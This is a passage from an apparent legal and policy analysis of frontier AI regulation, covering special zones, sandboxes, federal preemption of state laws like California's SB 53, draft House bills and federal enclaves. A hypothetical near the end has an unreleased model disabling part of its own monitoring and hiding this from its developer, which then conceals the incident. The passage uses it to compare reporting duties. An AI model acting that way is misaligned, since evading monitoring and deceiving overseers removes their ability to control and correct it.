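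Freedom Cities would relax rules by location instead of by application. Trump proposed up to ten of them on federal land in 2023. In *Freedom Cities*, Lutter (2025) set out a plan for the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new cities with their own rules. He would waive reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He would also override local zoning, cut licensing time for small nuclear reactors to 12 to 18 months, and let agency heads waive or speed up some of their own rules. The plan is relevant to AI partly because cheap power would attract data centers. The draft bill that Bloomberg Law saw in April 2025 goes much further, and Bell says that states would have almost as little power over these cities as they have over a military base.

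For a frontier developer, that exemption from state law would matter more than any other, because the Clean Water Act and the tax code have little to do with model safety. A company that trained and used a model entirely inside such a city could argue that SB 53 did not apply there. Whether it would be right depends on the legal status of the land. Congress could settle the matter by making compliance with a frontier safety law a condition of moving in. American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) envisages private developers taking 5 to 25 years to build the cities, although a data center could open long before the town around it was finished.

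Special compute zones are a narrower idea, in which the government speeds up permits and power for AI data centers but leaves the rules on models alone. Such a zone could even increase oversight, because the government would be the landlord. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends monthly reports to a federal agency and adds that Congress may require projects on federal land to follow state and local rules. AI Now's main concern is the data centers, but Congress could use the same lease to require reports on dangerous models.

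The EU's sandboxes have little in common with Cruz's besides the name. National authorities supervise companies while they test high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants, and prepare them for sale. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, stresses that the authorities can't relax the rules and that a company gets no presumption of compliance when it leaves. But companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith escape fines under the act, and they may reuse some personal data to develop systems that serve an important public interest. As adopted in 2024, the act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026.

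Ahern surveyed the public record of all 27 countries' preparations as of June 2025 and concluded that their approaches differed enough to threaten a uniform reading of the act. A company might take a hiring tool to the authority with the most lenient interpretation of "human oversight" and then sell it across the single market. Governments have a motive to be lenient because each hopes to attract AI businesses. Ahern presents this "sandbox arbitrage" as a risk, not as something she observed. She would keep the national sandboxes but have the European Commission and the AI Board, where every member state has a representative, issue common rules and guidance. Frontier models are less exposed to this risk because the Commission itself enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models.

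Some of these schemes would teach regulators too little to be called experiments. Suppose 20 companies get a two-year waiver from a safety rule, and without the rule each has a 1% chance of a serious accident per year. The chance that none has one is about 67%. If none has one, OSTP could truthfully tell Congress that all 20 companies had operated safely without the rule, but it would have learned almost nothing. Regulators can use a sandbox to learn within months whether a lender's explanations confuse people, but to judge whether a rule against a rare catastrophe is worth keeping, they would have to test the models directly. Bell's word "contained" is also doubtful for AI, because a model trained in one city can be copied elsewhere.

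### Why a lighter zone may change little

Skeptics can accept most of these criticisms and still think the zones matter little. Suppose Larkspur moves its next training run to a Utah zone that offers exemption from everything except criminal law. Its head office, engineers and customers stay where they were, so California, New York State and the EU can all still regulate it. Its chips are subject to American export controls wherever they go. Larkspur gets a quick building permit, but it wouldn't gain much more unless it moved its staff and gave up its best markets.

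The SANDBOX Act fits this picture fairly well, since state laws would still apply under every waiver and customers could still sue. The draft Freedom Cities bill fits less well because its purpose is to keep the states out.

The supply of chips also limits how many places could serve as havens for training. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips, and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Smuggling happens, but on a smaller scale than frontier training needs. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take about a year and a half to complete a 10^26-operation training run that 30,000 chips could finish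 in a little over three months.

The skeptics' argument is strong for training and paid access but much weaker for a finished model, because someone with a copy could run it in a place with no customers, staff or sales for a regulator to reach.

### When strict rules push use out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against strict rules. He accepts that people can strip the safety training from open-weight models. Researchers did it with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and it worked on a closed model that allowed customization as well as on an open one. But he argues that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, people will keep using AI through unauthorized tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, which nobody monitors. He says this would affect poorer countries most, because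 they can't train their own models and depend on downloads. He would rather keep models open and build safeguards into the chips, so that the hardware could verify what was running on it. He also sees value in a middle course of monitored cloud services with subsidized access.

His evidence shows that evasion happens, but not that it outweighs the benefits of a restriction. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. That survey covers employees breaking an employer's rules, and few of them meant any harm.

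Suppose 1,000 people use a monitored biology model, ten of them intend harm, and the monitors catch five of those ten. The government then bans the model. Nine hundred users give up, and the other hundred, including eight of the ten who intend harm, switch to an unmonitored foreign copy. The ban has raised the number who go uncaught from five to eight. If only three of the ten had switched, the ban would have lowered that number to three. Gomes's argument therefore depends on how determined the dangerous users are and how good the monitoring was, and he measures neither.

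The argument also applies better to online services than to the open-weight models in his title. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop has already left the monitored channel, as Gomes observes about popular tools for local use. So banning the publication of a new open-weight model doesn't take anyone out of a supervised system. His proposed remedy could restore supervision, but the chips already in use don't have it.

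### What would settle the argument

Much of this dispute is about whether companies actually move, which researchers could check. Most of the evidence so far consists of threats and surveys, and a founder who is considering a move may have been considering it for years. A useful count would separate companies that moved their head offices from those that moved only a training run and those that stayed put but withheld a product from a strict market. Abiri's argument about pressure on legislatures would still hold if hardly any companies moved, provided that lawmakers believed the threats. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so researchers could begin counting in California now.

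To last, a haven has to protect its tenants from foreign governments that control the chips, the payment systems and the largest markets. It also has to keep its own government's support, which Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, lost after an election. If havens usually fail on one of these points, the skeptics are right and critics can worry less about companies escaping regulation. But if a few last, they could matter a great deal, because a company that only wants to run a finished model needs only one stable host.

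Supporters of experiments need to show that lighter zones produce evidence that regulators use. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* counts more than fifty countries with financial sandboxes and notes that Utah opened one for all industries in 2021. Yet Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and policymakers report mixed results on whether they increase competition. Financial sandboxes tend to attract more venture investment, which suggests that investors like them but doesn't show that regulators learned anything.

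The SANDBOX Act would at least require each company to report its risks and any accidents. Each year, OSTP would send Congress a list of waived rules to repeal or amend, and both houses could approve those changes by simple majority. Most of the evidence would come from companies that want to keep their waivers, through an office whose task is to promote AI. An independent evaluator and a comparison group of firms that still followed the rule would make the results much more believable.

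## What happens to state AI laws when Washington moves to override them

If the federal government voided SB 53 everywhere, a developer wouldn't need to move to a special zone to escape it. Congress could void the law by statute, but a president can't void it by order, and courts would do so only on fairly narrow grounds. Republican leaders have tried all three routes against state AI laws since 2025, and SB 53 is still in force. How much oversight a future attempt would remove depends heavily on when the state duties end and the federal ones begin.

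### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a federal law, judges must follow the federal one. The conflict can take three forms.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. After a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, he sued the manufacturer under New York's ordinary negligence law. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) because a verdict that the design was unsafe would have imposed a state requirement. If Congress used the same words for AI, they could block lawsuits by people injured by a model as well as state reporting rules.

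In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so fully that courts infer it left the states no room. Nuclear safety is the standard example. California had halted new reactors until federal regulators approved a way to dispose of spent fuel. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that states could not regulate nuclear safety, but it upheld the halt because it accepted California's explanation that its concern was cost. A state could hardly claim that a frontier AI law had a purpose other than safety, so it would have trouble using the same defense.

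Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier, who was hurt in a 1987 Honda with no airbag, argued that local law required one. The Supreme Court ruled for Honda because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags were phased in.

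None of this currently affects SB 53. Congress has not expressly overridden it or regulated the field so thoroughly as to exclude state law, and developers can comply with it without breaking federal law. SB 53 also leaves room for later federal rules. Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and California's Office of Emergency Services may accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

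Whether a federal statute sets a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not usually depends on a sentence or two. Words like those in the medical device law create a ceiling. A floor needs a savings clause, which preserves stricter state rules. A savings clause can fail, as it did in *Geier*, where the car-safety statute had one for lawsuits and the plaintiff still lost. Congress could prevent this in an AI law by adding that a stricter state duty never counts as an obstacle to the federal one.

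### Why an executive order is not enough

The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, treaties and federal laws above state law, so a president's instruction binds the states only if it rests on one of these. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, as an international court had ordered. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas because Congress had never turned the international judgment into domestic law.

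Trump's order of 11 December 2025 is subject to the same limit and doesn't void any state law. Jung recounts that a month earlier Trump had declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Its exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI don't include frontier safety.

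The order also asks two agencies to look for ways to preempt state AI laws under statutes they already administer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when a state rule that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. An agency rule can override state law only within the authority Congress gave the agency, and no statute plainly gives the FCC authority over AI models. The FCC lost a similar case over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2018 it repealed its own net neutrality rules and barred states from writing replacements. A federal appeals court struck down the bar in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), and California's net neutrality law later took effect.

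The order has influenced legislatures more than it has changed the law. The threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), an update from a firm that tracks state legislation. The administration also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. Yet the number of state AI bills kept growing, and the Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list. Pressure that stops a state from passing a bill can also leave a gap, and no court will review that pressure.

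### Rules that reach outside the state

The order's drafters complained that some states regulate beyond their borders. A similar objection can be made under the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this power that states may not unduly interfere with interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids states to favor their own businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

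For decades, companies also argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control conduct elsewhere. The Supreme Court considered this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild barns to comply. All nine justices rejected a general ban on state laws with such effects, noting that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere. The Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' suit by five votes to four.

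The Court left in place an older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions between people or companies with no connection to the state. Six justices also thought courts could still weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*, although they disagreed about whether the farmers had shown a large enough burden.

SB 53 looks safer than Proposition 12 on both counts. It requires Larkspur to publish documents and report incidents, but not to build its model differently. The burden is paperwork, and the benefit is early warning of a catastrophe. A state that blocked releases would have a harder case, because a company can't easily withhold a model from only one state. California would also have a weak case against a Texas developer with no staff, customers or contracts in California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention any link to the state,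 so a court would probably interpret it to require one. Texas or Congress would have to write a rule for the Texas developer.

Congress can also settle the issue in the states' favor. Courts uphold state laws that burden interstate commerce when Congress has clearly approved them, so a federal floor that expressly allowed stricter state laws would end most of these arguments.

### The suit over Colorado's law

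The first suit in which the Justice Department joined a company against a state AI law concerned hiring and lending, not frontier models. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 AI law, in *xAI v. Weiser*. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), xAI argued that the law compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

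The Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit on 24 April and made only an equal protection argument. It argued that the law forces developers to discriminate by making them liable when a system's results differ by race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity. The December order had listed the Commerce Clause first among the task force's possible grounds, but the department didn't mention effects on interstate trade in its complaint.

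Weiser then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, and xAI agreed to wait for the state's rulemaking before making that request. Colorado replaced the law in May, which probably leaves the court little to decide about the 2024 text and means the case produced no ruling on whether states may regulate AI. The agreement still shows that a suit can open a gap in enforcement without a judgment, in this case for one company for some weeks.

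The Justice Department's argument would not work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's vagueness claim might apply to a phrase such as "materially" raising catastrophic risk, though developers helped popularize such language in their own safety policies. The First Amendment claim is the more serious threat because SB 53 requires companies to publish statements. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Test results on biological weapons are more factual and less political than those reports, but requiring a company to explain how it judges "acceptable" risk is closer to demanding its opinions.

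xAI has already brought this dispute to California. It sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The trial court refused to block the law, and by late April 2026 xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California. A broad win for xAI there would weaken SB 53 as well. It would also leave a worse gap than most bills in Congress would, because a court can strike down a disclosure duty but can't write a federal one in its place. Even then, California could keep confidential incident reports to the state, which are easier to defend than compelled publication.

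### The attempts to pause state law

The broadest attempt came in the 2025 budget bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the technology policy nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. Negotiators cut the proposed pause from ten years to five before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the bill.

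SB 53 was not yet law, so the pause would have stopped it from taking effect as a binding rule, and nothing would have replaced it. The Senate version was technically milder than a ban because it attached conditions to broadband money, and a state could have kept its laws by giving up the money. The House version was a flat ban, which raised a problem under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't forbid state laws without regulating private parties. Congress could probably have fixed this by giving developers a right to operate free of state rules, as the Court said the airline deregulation law did for airlines.

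Republicans next tried to attach a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but they dropped the block in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune calling the measure "controversial" and reports that he suggested a compromise that would leave states some authority. Trump signed his executive order days later.

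The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, according to *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Manatt. The framework isn't binding, and its limits on states are narrower than those of the 2025 pause. Biometric Update reports that states would keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection, zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, which is most of what SB 53 does.

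### The June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft of 2 June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. General laws, common-law lawsuits and state laws on what happens once a model is deployed would survive. Trahan's office said in a document quoted by Roll Call that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that the bill would also displace California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on watermarks.

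Unlike the 2025 pause, the draft includes federal rules, and one of them is better than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, theft of its weights or failure of its safety measures, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's reporting threshold. Large developers would also need licensed outside auditors.

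The timing is much worse, because the bar on state law would take effect on the day of enactment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would then have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework. Larkspur could take down the framework that California now requires and publish no replacement until the following year. It would still have to publish a federal report with each new model, because that duty would apply immediately.

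The draft would also leave out some companies that SB 53 covers. To count as a "frontier developer" under the draft, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. SB 53 sets no revenue minimum for its basic duties. A start-up can spend investors' money on an enormous training run years before it has customers. With $20 million in revenue, it would owe no federal reports, and the draft would also stop states from regulating its development work. Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test.

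The draft also leaves unclear what would happen to state rules on internal deployment. The preemption section defines development as everything a developer does before deployment, and deployment as making a model "available for use". Elsewhere the draft defines deployment as release to a third party, but the preemption section's definition doesn't mention third parties. If Larkspur's engineers use an unreleased model every day, California could argue that the model is already available for use and that the state's rules on internal use survive. Larkspur could reply that the model is still in development. Adding "including use inside the company" to one of the preemption section's two definitions would settle the question.

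The bar would expire after three years, along with the audit system and CAISI's legal mandate. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so any state laws still on the books would presumably become enforceable again. LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework yet but opposed passing it because the group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

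Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced a revised bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue minimum for basic duties and shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside assessor to report at least every six months.

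Preemption would cover only outside audits, incident reports, and what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they concern what employees may disclose. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases, a site that carries congressional press releases. That description fits the subjects covered, but the bar on state laws would be permanent because the June draft's three-year limit is gone.

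The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects, and its effect depends largely on what "new" means. If it means later than the federal act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would stay in force and the bill would preempt only future laws. If it means additional to the federal duties, the bill would preempt much of both laws immediately. The words "or enforce" don't settle the question, because they could refer to enforcing existing laws or only future ones. Courts might take years to decide. Congress could remove the doubt by listing the state laws it means to keep.

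Its rules on incident reporting would create a gap that the June draft did not clearly create. The federal duty to report would apply only to frontier models, but the bar on state rules would cover incidents "involving an AI model" of any kind. Suppose thieves stole the weights of a specialized model that designs viruses. If the model wasn't general-purpose, its maker would owe no federal report, and a state could not write a new rule that singled out AI developers and required one. Existing criminal law would still apply to the thieves. The Commerce Department could also raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if smaller models became dangerous.

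Adding one sentence to both House bills could repair most of these defects. It would keep a state law on a covered subject enforceable against a developer until the matching federal duty applied to that developer. Larkspur would never face two sets of duties on the same point, and states could still regulate the virus-model company.

Making the bill a floor, as Trahan now wants, would largely solve the problem with thresholds, since states could cover the companies that federal law left out. It would solve the timing problem only if the text kept state laws in force until federal rules were in place.

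In the Senate, Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the bill that would combine a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Stan adds that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Without a text, outsiders cannot check the bill for gaps. Its duty of care could replace SB 53's reporting rules or leave the government with no reports to read until after an accident. Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed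 by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### One unreported incident under each law

In March 2027 Larkspur's engineers discover that an unreleased model they have been using to write code has been switching off part of its own monitoring and hiding the fact. This happened in ordinary use, not in a test, and it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, though nobody was hurt. The company says nothing for 100 days after its report was due.

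Larkspur has broken two state laws. California gives it 15 days to report a model that deceives its developer in this way. New York's law also applies, because some of the engineers work in Manhattan, and it gives Larkspur 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in each state. If Congress had passed the House version of the 2025 pause, neither state could have enforced its rule, and Larkspur could have kept the incident secret without breaking any law written for AI.

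Under the June draft, a developer's reporting duties would depend on the date. If Congress had enacted it on 1 January 2027, CAISI would have had until the end of June to open its reporting channel. In March, Larkspur would have had no federal form to file, and it would have argued that California's rule was already void. Its only federal reporting duty would have been to tell the police within 24 hours about any incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, since that duty doesn't depend on the channel. Once the channel opened, the ordinary deadline would have been 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would leave the same 180-day gap, unless the word "new" spares existing state laws.

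| Law in force | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report | Most Larkspur could owe after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The two states | $1 million to each state |
| 2025 pause, House version | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| June draft, before the channel opens | None that is clearly enforceable | Nobody, or California if its rule survives | Nothing, or $1 million to California |
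| June draft, after the channel opens | 15 days | CAISI | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act, after the channel opens | 72 hours | Commerce Department | $100 million |
| A floor that keeps both state laws | As at present, plus the federal deadline | The two states and the federal government | $100 million, plus $1 million to each state |

The federal penalties are much larger because each day of a continuing violation counts separately under both House bills, at up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft may be less strict than the state laws, since those don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could be true for a company that broke many rules on one day, but a company that hid a single incident for months would face a far heavier penalty under the federal bills than under state law.

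How well a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks discovery is. If Larkspur thinks the chance is 5%, the California penalty would cost it an expected $50,000 and the federal one $5 million. Discovery will usually depend on an employee or an auditor. The June draft has stronger whistleblower protection than SB 53, because it would protect any employee or contractor who reported a breach of federal AI law and would award double back pay for retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, but it would require a company of Larkspur's size to hire an outside auditor every year if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Under the 2025 pause, an engineer would have had little to report, because the company's silence would have broken no rule.

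### What Washington can do without a new statute

Federal officials already have some power over frontier models, but very little of it takes the form of rules. The June 2026 framework is voluntary, so companies can legally decline to join it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what the government tests for or what it does when a model fails.

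The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June had a firmer basis in export controls, which are binding law and cover software and technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells access online often can't tell which customers are foreign, so an export order can force it to withdraw a model from Americans too. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the October analysis in Lawfare. Developers have seen what can follow a refusal, so the framework may be less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

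Export controls do little about an American team using a dangerous model inside an American company, unless the model or its technical details reach foreigners. The rules have also generally exempted software that anyone can download, which would make it hard to act after a company had published a model's weights. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary process by which companies challenge agencies in court, so officials can act quickly but don't have to explain themselves to a judge in the usual way. The government can enforce its decisions but has no published rule that tells Larkspur what to do. If Congress voided SB 53, export controls would not require companies to report incidents.

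A president might be able to use an older statute to impose federal requirements on AI companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industry for national defense, to demand reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before the rule became final. A later president could try again if Congress keeps the act's survey powers in force. Such an order would bind companies because it would rest on a statute, unlike Trump's December order, which does not bind states. But the next president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

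The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a proper legal basis for suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, more than twice the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No state law now gives officials this power, so the federal bill would add oversight on this point.

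The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of June if officials gave that reason, but not clearly if they said they were keeping technology away from China. Larkspur would then get a hearing if the government restricted its model as an imminent catastrophic risk, but not if it restricted the model as an export. Congress could require the same hearing for any export order that takes a model away from American users.

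## Whether state AI laws apply on federal land

Federal power can also keep a state AI law from applying on a particular piece of land without a new act of Congress. In a federal enclave, which is land inside a state over which the federal government has accepted some or all of the state's lawmaking power, most state laws passed since the transfer of that power don't apply. This matters now because federal agencies are offering land for AI data centers. But federal ownership alone doesn't make land an enclave. On most federal land the government is only a landowner, and a private tenant has to obey state law much as it would on private land. Which rule covers a given data center depends on when the government acquired the land and what powers the state gave up.

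### How the federal government acquires a state's powers

The Enclave Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, gives Congress "exclusive Legislation" over the national capital and over places bought with a state legislature's consent for forts, arsenals, dockyards "and other needful Buildings". The Supreme Court reads "other needful Buildings" to include post offices, courthouses and dams. When the federal government buys land for such a purpose with the state's consent, the state's power to make laws for that land passes to Congress.

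A state can also cede its power over land that the federal government already owns. The government owned the site of Fort Leavenworth before Kansas became a state in 1861, and Congress admitted Kansas without reserving power over the fort. Kansas ceded that power in 1875 but kept the right to tax railroads there. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Fort Leavenworth Railroad v. Lowe* (1885) because the federal government hadn't bought the land with Kansas's consent and so had only the powers that Kansas ceded. Congress could have avoided this limit by reserving power over the fort at statehood, as it did for Yellowstone. The Utah State Legislature's *Federal Acquisition of Public Lands* (2024) lists consent, cession and reservation as the routes to federal jurisdiction, the same three that a federal study listed in the 1950s.

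States have given up different amounts of power over federal land. The General Services Administration's *Inventory Report on Jurisdictional Status of Federal Areas Within the States* (2019), a reprint of a 1962 inventory, gives the standard definitions. Under exclusive jurisdiction, the state keeps only the right to serve court papers there. Under concurrent jurisdiction, the state and the federal government both hold the state's full lawmaking power. Under partial jurisdiction, the state keeps some further power, such as the power to tax, and gives up the rest. A proprietorial interest means the federal government owns the land but has acquired none of the state's power over it.

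Courts read a state's reserved powers narrowly. California kept the right to tax when it ceded Yosemite. The Supreme Court held in 1938 that the state could therefore tax liquor sales in the park but could not require liquor licenses, according to *Taxing Authority in Federal Areas*, a Congressional Research Service report (Ball 2022). A state that had kept only its taxing power could not use that power to demand safety reports from an AI company.

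The date of the transfer matters because Congress changed the rules in 1940. For a century before that, federal law had required a state's consent before the government built on land it had bought there. States wanted the post offices and arsenals, so many passed general statutes consenting to every purchase in advance, and courts presumed that the government had accepted whatever power a state offered. The act of 1 February 1940, now 40 U.S.C. § 3112, reversed the presumption. A federal official must now formally accept jurisdiction, usually in a notice to the governor, and until then the government is conclusively presumed to have none. *Territorial Jurisdiction*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, cites *Adams v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal court could not try soldiers for a rape on an Army base because the Army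 had not filed its acceptance.

The 1940 act does not apply to earlier transfers. Land that the government bought for a fort in 1918 with the state's consent is therefore probably an enclave, but land that it bought in 1942 is one only if a federal official notified the state in writing that the government accepted jurisdiction.

### Why state law stops at the date of transfer

When a state cedes jurisdiction over land to the federal government, the land could have no law on contracts, property or accidents, because Congress rarely writes such laws for enclaves. The Supreme Court solved this problem in *Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway v. McGlinn* (1885). A train had killed McGlinn's cow at Fort Leavenworth in 1881, six years after Kansas ceded the fort. An 1874 Kansas statute made railroads pay for livestock killed on unfenced track. The Court upheld McGlinn's $45 award, borrowing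 a rule from international law that when territory changes hands, the old private law stays in force until the new government changes it.

State laws passed after a state transfers jurisdiction over land to the federal government don't apply there. *James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940) concerned a worker who fell to his death at the site of a new post office in New York City, where the contractor hadn't laid the floor planks that state law required. The Supreme Court applied the planking rule because New York had enacted it before the transfer. It added that later state statutes would not apply and that only Congress could keep the law there current.

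The Court allowed an exception in *Paul v. United States* (1963), which concerned the price of milk at three California military bases. State officials set minimum prices and revised them as costs changed. If only the prices in force at the date of transfer had applied, the bases would have been paying wartime prices in 1963. The Court ruled that current price orders could apply if the same basic scheme had been in force when the government acquired the land, except where they conflicted with federal purchasing rules.

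That exception does little to extend SB 53 to existing enclaves, because California enacted the statute in 2025 and it does not update an older regulatory scheme. SB 53 is too new to apply on a parcel that California ceded in 1938. If California ceded land in 2027, SB 53 might continue to apply there as federal law. California's later amendments would not apply, however, so a Freedom City built on that land could still be using the 2027 text decades later.

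### What Congress has brought up to date

Congress has updated the law that applies in enclaves on a few subjects, including crime. In 1825 it made state crimes punishable in enclaves as federal crimes, but only those that already existed. After six updates, it rewrote the Assimilative Crimes Act in 1948 so that changes in state criminal law apply in enclaves automatically. Gerald Sharpnack, who was charged with sex crimes at an Air Force base in Texas under a 1950 state statute, argued that Congress couldn't adopt laws that Texas hadn't yet written. The Supreme Court rejected his argument in 1958.

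Congress has also applied current state law on wrongful death, personal injury and workers' compensation in federal enclaves, and it lets states collect income, sales and fuel taxes there. *Trapped in the Amber* (DeVeaux, 2012), a law review article, lists areas Congress has left out, including wages, workplace discrimination, consumer protection and most contracts. Congress has not applied state frontier AI rules either. The Assimilative Crimes Act can't bring SB 53 into an enclave, because the Act borrows only state crimes and SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties.

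### "Friction, not fiction"

Two Supreme Court cases seem to give states more room to act in federal enclaves. In *Howard v. Commissioners of the Sinking Fund* (1953), Louisville annexed the land under a naval ordnance plant and taxed the people who worked there. The workers argued that the plant had stopped being part of Kentucky when the federal government took jurisdiction. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a state may act in an enclave as long as it doesn't interfere with federal authority there ("it is friction, not fiction, to which we must give heed"). In *Evans v. Cornman* (1970), the Court ruled that people living on the grounds of the National Institutes of Health could vote in Maryland, partly because so much Maryland law already applied to them.

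California could use these cases to argue that an old deed should not stop the state from requiring a private company to report to it about the company's own model, since the report creates no friction with the Army. Some courts have reasoned this way. A California appeals court applied state child-protection law in an enclave, and a Texas court upheld a property tax that depended on whether an Army depot was inside the state.

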